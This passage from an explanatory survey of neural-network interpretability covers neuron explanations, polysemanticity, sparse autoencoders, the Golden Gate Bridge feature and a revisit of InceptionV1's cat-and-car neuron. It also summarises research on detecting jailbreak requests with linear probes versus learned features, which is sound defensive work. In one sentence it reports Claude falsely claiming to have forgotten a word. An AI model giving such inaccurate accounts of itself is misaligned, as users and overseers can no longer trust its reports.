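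Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 best explanations. For each, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences, to see whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large collection of text for passages on which the neuron fired and checked whether those passages fitted the explanation.

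On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fitted its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired. A neuron explained as responding to "days of the week" didn't fire on "Thursday" but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing. Even so, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on it.

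Huang and colleagues explain the difference using a neuron that fires only on "2000" but whose explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Suppose a test contains the tokens "in", "May", "2000" and "2001". The actual activations are 0, 0, 10 and 0, and the predicted ones are 0, 0, 10 and 10, so the correlation is 0.58. Without "2001" in the test, the correlation is 1.

The original scores used ten excerpts per neuron, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones will include it is about 0.5%. The mistaken explanation would therefore almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues avoided this by writing test sentences for everything the explanation covers, including "2001".

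### Different texts, different meanings

The choice of text can also change what a unit seems to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model from Google that processes whole sentences at once. They first looked at the sentences that gave the highest values for a unit they called neuron 221, then repeated the search in other collections:

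| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who used only one collection would have given the unit a clear and convincing label that was wrong for the other two.

Two people then judged sets of ten sentences from four collections. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that gave the highest values for a neuron, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections. However, the judges also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has a special meaning.

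Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two facts about BERT. It gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, and sentences from different collections mostly occupy separate regions of the resulting space. Whichever direction one chooses, the top sentences in one collection are therefore often close together and resemble each other. Similarly, Norway's northernmost settlements are mostly fishing villages and Italy's are Alpine villages, but "north" doesn't mean either kind of village.

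Each of these units is one of the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence, not a neuron in the sense used elsewhere for transformers. Unlike MLP neurons, these units don't each pass through a nonlinearity. This may be why random directions did as well as individual units here, whereas in Bau and colleagues' AlexNet experiment, random mixtures had far fewer concept detectors than the original units.

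A neuron's strongest activations can also be misleading for MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues examined the "prime factors" neuron on 300 million tokens and found that it responded to many unrelated phrases. On 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those 20 examples would probably have called it a neuron for a fragment of German.

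One remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that help predict a specific next token, using the Pile, a text collection assembled from many smaller ones. The strongest examples for its neurons came from at least two of these smaller collections, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. But the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead researchers if its highest activations all occur in one kind of text.

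### How much the strongest activations matter

A description of a neuron's strongest activations might be enough if the neuron had most of its influence there. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this in ResNet-50, the image classifier with the lipstick and wild boar neuron. They set each neuron to zero and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each image. They then added up the sizes of these changes, whether they helped or hurt, and calculated what share came from the images that activated the neuron most:

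| Images included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 0.03% | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

The top 0.2% is 100 images out of 50,000, more than many automatic methods use. Each contributes about seven or eight times as much to the total as an average image, but they are so few that together they contribute little.

Weaker activations can also have a different meaning. Neuron 136 in one of the last layers is highly active for snow and skiing and less active for dog-like animals. Someone who examined only the top images would call it a snow neuron. For the neurons as a whole, the strongest activations matter somewhat more in the last layers, where the top 0.2% account for 2% of the effect.

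These percentages may not apply to language models. A neuron that is almost always at zero, as one for a rare phrase might be, could have most of its effect on a small fraction of tokens. Bricken and colleagues point out that in their one-layer model, larger activations have proportionally larger effects on the token scores, so describing the larger ones correctly matters most. If a neuron matters a lot for a rare but important kind of input, its strongest activations may also be worth studying even if they add little to its total effect.

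### Two meanings or one word

The tests described so far can miss a mixed neuron, but a test can also wrongly classify a neuron as mixed. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a neuron that fires for "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers. A test based on meaning might classify this neuron as mixed because the two meanings are unrelated, but the neuron may simply respond to the word "bank".

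To separate the word from its meaning, they chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses. They used sentences in which people had already marked the sense of each word, then compared which MLP neurons were active on the word in pairs of sentences. With made-up numbers, the average overlap in the four kinds of pair might be:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
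| **Same word** | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Different word** | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Ait Hou and Hwa compare the influence of word and meaning with

ratio = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

which here is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. The ratio is 0 if word and meaning matter equally and 1 if only the word matters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. In all nine models they tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning.

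Ait Hou and Hwa then applied standard measures of mixing to the same data. For neurons that these measures flagged as mixed, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form and didn't involve a genuinely different concept. This figure applies only to inputs containing words with several senses, which made up all of the data, and they say it isn't a general rate. It also describes pairs of inputs, so it doesn't mean that 57% of mixed neurons are really clean.

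Their corrected measure better indicates how many verdicts would change. In GPT-2, it reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider this a conservative estimate because they corrected for only the 50 neurons per word that responded to it most consistently and specifically. But a neuron that responds to "bank" in both senses could also respond to Korean text, and this comparison wouldn't reveal that.

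Part of the overlap may also come from when the activations were measured. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so at the word "bank" in "the bank was muddy" it has not yet processed "muddy", which shows which sense is meant. Two models in the study, BERT and ELECTRA, can use the words on both sides. The influence of the word form declined more steeply over their layers, as one would expect if missing context caused part of the overlap.

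### Describing several meanings separately

If a neuron has four meanings, a single short explanation will either leave some out or become too vague to predict much. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore had language models write a separate explanation for each meaning.

First, GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and drafts a broad description. It then splits the draft into single conditions, such as "fires at the symbol #". Another model converts each condition into numbers that represent its meaning, and a clustering program groups similar conditions. The condition nearest the centre of each group becomes the first explanation of one meaning. Finally, GPT-4o revises each explanation in up to five rounds, proposing eight versions per round and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations on held-out text.

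They used this on neurons in four layers of each of three models. Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the layer, while Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. In one Llama layer, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51.

This shows that feedback improves the wording, but it doesn't show how much describing several meanings instead of one helps. The main comparison was between the procedure with and without rewriting, and both versions had the same number of meanings. Liu and colleagues compare their method with older ones, which give each neuron one description, on only a few examples. They also chose the 200 neurons that fired most often in each layer, so their averages may not hold for other neurons.

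The number of meanings is also less solid than it looks, because the program groups GPT-4o's descriptions and not the texts that activate the neuron. One Llama neuron ended up with three meanings:

- the token "Rolla", a town in Missouri
- towns with notable institutions or events
- any town or city in the world

The second includes the first, and the third includes both, so a neuron that fired for every town in the world would also fire for Rolla. An older method described the same neuron as responding to certain American cities, and listed Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. All eight are college towns, which would be a single concept and would explain why Rolla is on the list and most cities aren't.

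Another neuron had six explanations, all about programming. Three concerned comments or the symbol "#", which begins a comment in Python. The first draft also mentioned words like "Calculate", but none of the six final explanations did. So the procedure can count one meaning several times and omit another.

### What counts as one concept

The number of meanings a neuron has depends on how one counts them. The neuron in the one-layer model that responds to languages other than English is an example. Suppose that 50% of such a neuron's activations are on Korean, 30% on Russian, 15% on Arabic and 5% on HTTP requests. It has four meanings if each language is a separate concept, and two if "text that isn't English" is a single concept. It has only one if a meaning must also cover at least 90% of the activations to count. Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of the neurons in one language model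 have one main function depends on such choices.

Testing predictions can rule out some descriptions of a neuron. If the neuron responds to "text that isn't English", it should also fire on Hindi. If it doesn't, that description is too broad, and "Korean, Russian or Arabic" would be more accurate. But adding another item can almost always make such a list a little more accurate, so at some point one has to stop.

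Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2 × "dog" + 1 × "pet", and use the sum to predict its activation on new images. Their program adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when the next one improves the prediction by less than a chosen minimum. The number of concepts a neuron appears to have therefore depends partly on that minimum. It also depends on which concepts are available, since a program without "college town" in its list might need several others to describe the Rolla neuron.

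It is harder to tell whether a neuron is mixed when it doesn't follow a distinction that people usually make. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the names of athletes in particular sports, but most turned out to respond to everything about the sport. The apparent hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or certain past participles. It may combine several grammatical categories, or the model may have a single category that grammar books don't name.

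## Sparse autoencoders and the Golden Gate Bridge feature, 2023 to 2025

If a network stores concepts as directions, researchers may be able to look for those directions instead of working out how many meanings each neuron has. But nobody knows in advance which directions to look for, and even a layer with two neurons has infinitely many. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to find the directions that represent concepts. Bricken and colleagues used one to produce the directions that Adam Jermyn rated alongside the neurons of a one-layer model.

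### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce another model's activations, while the other model's weights stay fixed. Its first half, the encoder, takes a list of activations x and calculates one number for each hidden unit:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the unit's list of weights, and the dot stands for the same kind of weighted sum that an ordinary neuron calculates. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each number by a fixed direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

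reconstruction = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce a loss with two parts. If every direction has length 1, it is

loss = (distance between x and the reconstruction)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that discourages the autoencoder from using many hidden units at once.

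Suppose that a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, and that the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations perfectly in two ways:

- 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ
- 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ

The penalty favours the second, which describes the input with one direction instead of two. It also makes the strengths slightly too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 0.1, the loss for using (0.6, 0.8) with strength f is (5 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 4.95 rather than 5.

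A learned feature is one hidden unit of the autoencoder together with its direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. A dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has dimensions. The loss does not require a feature to mean anything to a person. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model itself represents each input with a few directions out of many. If this is correct, researchers hope that the sparsest accurate reconstruction will use the same directions.

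Stronger methods than autoencoders exist for finding such combinations, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these methods might extract information from the activations that the model itself can't access. An autoencoder is built much like a transformer's own MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at recovering features.

### Features from a one-layer model

The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the 512 neurons' activations. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team mostly studied one with 4,096. On Jermyn's 14-point scale, the median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. The feature median was taken over bands of activation strength, each scored separately, rather than over whole features. The sample was fairly small, with 412 bands from 162 features and neurons, but features also did better in an automated test. When Claude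 predicted which tokens' scores a unit raises, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% at high activations. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone examining the neurons one at a time would have found no sign of an Arabic detector.

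The feature misses some Arabic, including several examples of the prefix "al-" on which another Arabic feature fired instead. A second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.91, so the original feature isn't an accident of one training run.

The number of features for a topic depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. There were three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. One of their larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. They suspect there is an ideal set of features and small dictionaries merge similar ones. If there is no such set, deciding what counts as one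 concept is as hard for learned features as for neurons.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic then offered to the public. They used the residual stream halfway through the model instead of the neurons of an MLP layer. The stream has fewer dimensions, so training takes less compute. It also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, which helps if several of them build a feature together.

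They trained three dictionaries. Many features in the larger ones were "dead", meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% |

The largest therefore had about 12 million working features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

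In the largest dictionary, nearly all of the strongest activations of feature 31,164,353 are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team also tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every case, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had learned only from text.

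To check the label, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label well, while weaker ones also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. It was harder to test whether the feature fires every time a text is about the bridge, and Templeton and colleagues describe the Wikipedia sentences as only a basic check.

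The features with directions most similar to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and nearby Solano County are somewhat further away, and those for tourist regions such as the Médoc in France and the Isle of Skye are further still. This differs from the simplest toy models of superposition, where features that tended to occur together had directions at right angles if there was room. Bricken and colleagues had found similar clusters in their small model. Their explanation is that related features have similar directions because they should have similar effects on the model's predictions.

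Features split in the larger dictionaries here too. The smallest dictionary has a "San Francisco" feature, which corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers studying CLIP had found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that a direction represented the city instead. Claude, at least, does have a direction for San Francisco.

The largest dictionary's 12 million working features were far from a complete list. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary had roughly even odds of containing a concept whose frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of working features, or a little less than once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need around a billion working features. Templeton and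 colleagues estimated that finding every feature with current methods would take more computing power than training Claude had.

### Turning the feature up

The team steered the model by fixing the Golden Gate feature at ten times its highest observed activation. When asked about itself, Claude then said it was the bridge.

In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude with this feature amplified online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Willison describes asking the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", partly because of the bird's "striking orange color".

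This is good evidence that the direction is connected to the bridge in the model's own computation. The researchers had labelled the feature from the inputs that activate it, then turned it up in conversations where it would normally be inactive, so the label could easily have failed to predict the effect. However, the feature never reaches ten times its normal maximum activation on its own, so the demonstration provides little evidence about what it does at ordinary strengths.

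Some other experiments made smaller changes with more specific effects. One feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers in computer code. The team gave Claude a function that multiplies its inputs and asked for the result with 1 and 2. Claude normally answered 2. With the addition feature set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum.

The researchers also switched off features that were active at ordinary strengths. In one test, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". Switching off a feature for wanting to be alone or one for sadness reduced the likelihood of "sad" relative to "happy" the most. The most active features weren't always the ones that affected the answer most. Excluding features that fire at the start of any text, the second and third most active were for the "be" in "want to be" and for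 the word "alone".

### A direction and not a neuron

The Golden Gate feature is a direction spread over many entries of the residual stream. Anthropic's announcement calls it a "specific combination of neurons", which is a reasonable simplification. The entries aren't neurons, though neurons in earlier layers write to them.

The feature could still have been a copy of a single earlier neuron. To see how often that happens, Templeton and colleagues compared a random set of features from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so most had no close counterpart among the neurons. Individual neurons could have clear meanings even so, because several of them could together produce a feature. But the 50 random neurons the team inspected typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

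Some conclusions about neurons don't apply to directions. The model itself calculates and uses a neuron's activation, whereas a separate network calculates the Golden Gate feature's activation from the model's activations. A different dictionary could divide the same activations differently. In the example with the activations 3 and 4, a dictionary containing only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give two active features, while one that also contained (0.6, 0.8) could give just one, even though the model is the same.

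A direction is also harder to change in isolation than a neuron. Fixing a neuron's activation changes one number, but adding 10 units along a direction also adds 4 units along any neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.4. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature therefore probably amplified the Alcatraz feature somewhat too.

This feature is therefore evidence that Claude has a representation of the bridge that can influence what it writes. It neither supports nor rules out the existence of a neuron dedicated to the bridge.

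### What the reconstruction loses

If a dictionary captured everything important in a layer, replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction should hardly affect the model. Bricken and colleagues measured how far this was true with

share recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with the layer at zero − normal loss)

Here "loss" means the model's error in predicting the next token. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 4.0 without the MLP layer, and is 3.21 with the dictionary's reconstruction in its place. The share recovered is then 1 − 0.21/1.0 = 79%, the figure for the 4,096-feature dictionary. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features for 512 neurons, recovered 94.5%.

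So between 5.5% and 21% of the layer's contribution was missing, in a model with only one such layer. Bricken and colleagues advise caution with these percentages because they expect many rare features that each add very little. A researcher could still be looking for one of those rare features. In Claude, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained. This is a different measure, so it can't be compared directly with the 79%.

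A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the features are right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

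Other artificial data gave a much better result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, packed 512 known features into 256 dimensions. With enough hidden units and a sparsity penalty in the right range, an autoencoder recovered them almost perfectly. This shows that the method can work, but researchers studying a real model have no list of true features to check the results against.

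### Mixed features inside the dictionary

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to calling a unit "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" based on its strongest activations. Most of the text it fires on is unrelated to the bridge. This is compatible with the ratings by Claude 3 Opus. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire strongly on 50 tokens, 48 of them about the bridge, and weakly on 950, 100 of them about the bridge. The label would fit 96% of the strong activations but only about 15% of all activations.

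Templeton and colleagues expected this objection. They reply that very weak activations probably mean little and that the strongest affect the model most. Setting weak activations to zero can also make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. One participant in the discussion below the *Comments* post still thinks weak activations matter for understanding circuits. If a later feature combines a weak bridge activation with a weak activation of something else, researchers can't explain that feature without knowing what the weak bridge activation represents. Many small effects can also add up, as Oikarinen and Weng found for neurons in an image classifier.

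Ait Hou and Hwa looked for mixing in dictionaries that other researchers had trained on GPT-2 and a Pythia model. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the features active on ambiguous words such as "bank" responded about equally to two senses. A GPT-2 dictionary with four times as many features did hardly any better.

One example is feature 5132 in a dictionary of about 32,000 features for GPT-2. It fires about equally for both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "dance", and on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatic label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", which can't be right for a feature that fires so often.

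Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes the form of words rather than their meaning. This explanation is doubtful, since "foot" and "church" have no form in common. A feature for something more general, such as nouns or a position in the sentence, would also respond equally to both senses of a word. Whatever the feature represents, the example shows that a learned feature can have a specific label and still do little to distinguish inputs.

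Researchers usually score a dictionary by picking features at random and averaging their scores. This gives feature 5132 the same weight as one that fires once in a million tokens, so feature 5132 would hardly affect the result. But if about 50 features are active on a typical token, it alone accounts for around 1% of all activations, roughly 300 times its share of the dictionary. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tried weighting each feature's score by how often it fires.

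### Readable features in random networks

An untrained network hasn't learned any concepts, so if an autoencoder finds readable features in one, readable features alone aren't evidence that a trained network has learned anything.

Bricken and colleagues had run a test of this kind by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and they could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure.

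Heap and colleagues repeated the test on larger models, Pythia transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. Some of these versions had every weight replaced, and one kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. They also ran a control in which they kept the trained model but replaced a token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

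A language model then described each of 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. To score a description, the researchers marked some tokens in a text, and the language model used the description to judge whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. Features from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained network, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models, which may be why the one-layer test had looked more reassuring.

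The examples suggest how a random network can have readable features. In an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fires on the word "trainers", whether it means shoes or equipment for medical training. The word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and the random layers process that list in a consistent way. The autoencoder can therefore learn a direction for "trainers" even though the network has learned nothing about shoes. In the control, the word does not enter as the same list of numbers each time, so the autoencoder cannot learn a direction for it.

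Random weights can also preserve sparse structure that is already in the input. If the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same few features are active but have new directions. Heap and colleagues found signs that random MLP layers may even make sparse structure more pronounced, but they did not determine which effect explains their results.

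The features weren't equivalent, however. The researchers used entropy to measure how specific a feature was to particular tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if a feature fires on only one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. It rose in the later layers of trained models, where more abstract features would be expected, but tended to stay lower in the random models. Some features from trained models fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

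Heap and colleagues object to using average readability scores as evidence that autoencoders learn something extra from trained models, but they say they are not claiming that autoencoders learn nothing extra. They cite an earlier study of transformers trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

The Golden Gate feature is hard to explain as an artefact of this kind, because nothing in a random network would make it process the bridge's Greek name, its Korean name and a photograph of it similarly. But a dictionary with many features like this one could get roughly the same average score as a dictionary full of single-word features.

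### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In 2025, Smith and colleagues reported testing whether autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. These included requests that use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They hoped that a detector based on a few meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, which can use any direction in the activations and might pick up irrelevant details of the training examples.

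They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. The results went against the autoencoders:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | nearly perfect, including on new jailbreaks |
| One learned feature | couldn't even fit the training examples |
| About 20 learned features | fitted the training examples, but did clearly worse on new jailbreaks |

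Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations also did significantly worse than one on the originals. The autoencoder had therefore lost some of the information the task needed, and choosing better features from the same dictionary couldn't have recovered it.

The team decided to lower the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them. They said this result alone wouldn't have been enough, but other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, steering and making models forget information, and the few successes seemed to be on rather narrow tasks. They didn't call autoencoders useless or recommend that everyone stop working on them.

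No single feature detects harmful requests, possibly because the model represents "harmful intent" as a mixture of many concepts. In that case, a dictionary of separate concepts would be correct and still perform worse than a probe. Smith and colleagues mention this possibility, which would make the result weaker evidence that the features are wrong but wouldn't make the dictionary more useful for the task.

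For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues had compared a feature with a simple probe built from the same handful of examples they had used to find the feature. They couldn't interpret any of the probes, and most of the probes failed to steer the model, even where the feature worked. This doesn't conflict with the DeepMind team's result, because that team had thousands of labelled examples. A dictionary seems more likely to help when researchers have few examples or don't know what to look for.

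In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude would claim to have forgotten a word when a user asked it to, which a transformer can't do. Among the features active just before the answer, the researchers noticed one for internal conflict. When they set it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. The researchers say they might not have thought to look for this feature in advance.

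The DeepMind team also found the features helpful for exploring data. Using them, the team discovered that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets, and corrected this before comparing the detectors. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data. They don't rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that researchers with a promising idea can still reasonably work on better versions, as long as they don't take this as a sign that the current ones are already good.

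### Testing explanations against a dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis appeared to find meaningful activity in a dead salmon. The analysis ran so many comparisons that some gave a positive result by chance. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with large dictionaries. Among 12 million working features, a pattern with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing by accident in any one feature should turn up about 12 times.

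Correcting for the number of comparisons was enough to fix the salmon study. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because a record of what a network computed often fits more than one explanation. For example, the activations 3 and 4 fit "two features are active" and "one feature is active" equally well, and only the sparsity penalty favoured one over the other.

The paper therefore proposes treating an interpretability claim as a statistical and causal inference that researchers need to test against alternatives. One alternative is a null model, such as a random network, and Heap and colleagues recommend including this comparison routinely. Outperforming the null model wouldn't show which explanation of the trained network is correct, since both descriptions of the activations 3 and 4 could outperform it. To choose between them, researchers would need an experiment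 for which the two predict different results, such as removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) and observing what the model does.

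## The cat and car neuron examined again, October 2026

The observations of the cat and car neuron also fit more than one explanation. In 2020 the researchers who described it concluded that it responded to unrelated things. One of them, Cammarata, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread both this neuron and the circuit that seemed to store a car signal in dog neurons. They found both in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for this network, and that researchers can study a network's neurons directly without untangling them first.

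Cammarata presents this as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. The journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that "clean" means the network's internal organisation is coherent and people can read it directly, not that each neuron has only one job.

The 2020 paper was also fairly optimistic. Olah and colleagues wrote that even some neurons that had at first seemed inscrutable turned out to be understandable, and that some circuits compute simple logic, such as AND and XOR, over visual features. The cat and car neuron was an exception, but it became the standard example of why single neurons were hard to study.

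### A V shape

Under the new interpretation, neuron 55 responds to V shapes. According to 高, it responds to a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels push its value in the opposite direction.

The optimised images of 2020 showed whiskers and fur, which a V detector shouldn't need, but these could come from inputs to the neuron that respond to cats. If a V shape contributes 5 to the neuron's activation and whiskers contribute 0.5, the optimisation will add the whiskers to reach 5.5, and a researcher will see a cat. ImageNet contains many pictures of cats and dogs, which makes such details especially likely to appear.

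Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure's settings so that the artificial image activates the network along a path that real photographs also activate. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's value most. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so later layers never receive the negative values, but these values do show what the neuron's weights count against. A label that explains both what raises the value and what lowers it is less likely to fit by chance.

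The fireboat is better evidence for the V than either the cat or the car. Anyone who looks at cats and cars for long enough could come up with a shape they share, but the label "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to a fireboat. The V label can also be tested on new pictures. If it is right, the neuron should respond less to a flat-faced Persian cat than to a Siamese, and less to a car seen from the side, with two round wheels showing, than to one seen from the front. It should also respond to a plain drawing of a V. Olah and colleagues ran tests like these on the curve detectors, and neuron 55 should be tested the same way.

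Cat legs, which also activated the neuron in 2020, are a harder case. Two legs can form a V, but so can many other things, so the label must specify an angle, size and orientation before any picture could count against it. The new settings also carry a risk, because a researcher who adjusts a tool until its pictures make sense may be creating some of the pattern they show. The natural check would be to use photographs that weren't part of the adjustment.

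### The car signal in the dog neurons

In the other famous example, the network seemed to store a car detector's signal in dog neurons, so that later layers could recover it.

Spreading the car signal over dog neurons only helps the network if some later neuron combines their activations to recover the signal. It could do this by adding them up, as Gurnee and colleagues did with three neurons to pick out "social security".

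Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination" of cat and car. As 高 describes, the team's automated agents traced the circuit and cut its connections to see what changed. They concluded that the neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Images optimised to activate the neurons had shown dogs because the training data contains far more dogs than cars.

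The paper also says that the car signal continues from these neurons into the circuits that classify cars and dogs. This and the claim that nothing reads the car signal can both be true if later layers use each neuron for what it responds to. A circuit for cars can take "facing the camera" from one neuron and evidence of wheels from another, without reconstructing "car" from a pattern over supposed dog neurons.

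Pictures of cars from the side could distinguish between the two readings. A stored car signal should be present at any angle. If the neurons instead respond to objects that face the camera, they should respond much less to side views, and cutting the connections from the car detector should mostly affect how the network handles cars seen from the front.

Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019. It was the only one of its kind they published and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. One example is surprisingly little for a phenomenon that shaped several years of research, but there were other reasons to doubt single neurons. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the modern discussion to studies such as one by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, which found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations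 of neurons. It also notes that Geoffrey Hinton was discussing possible causes of mixed neurons in the early 1980s. The AlexNet experiment of Bau and colleagues later contradicted the 2013 result, but neither finding depends on neuron 55 or the car circuit.

### InceptionV1, retrained

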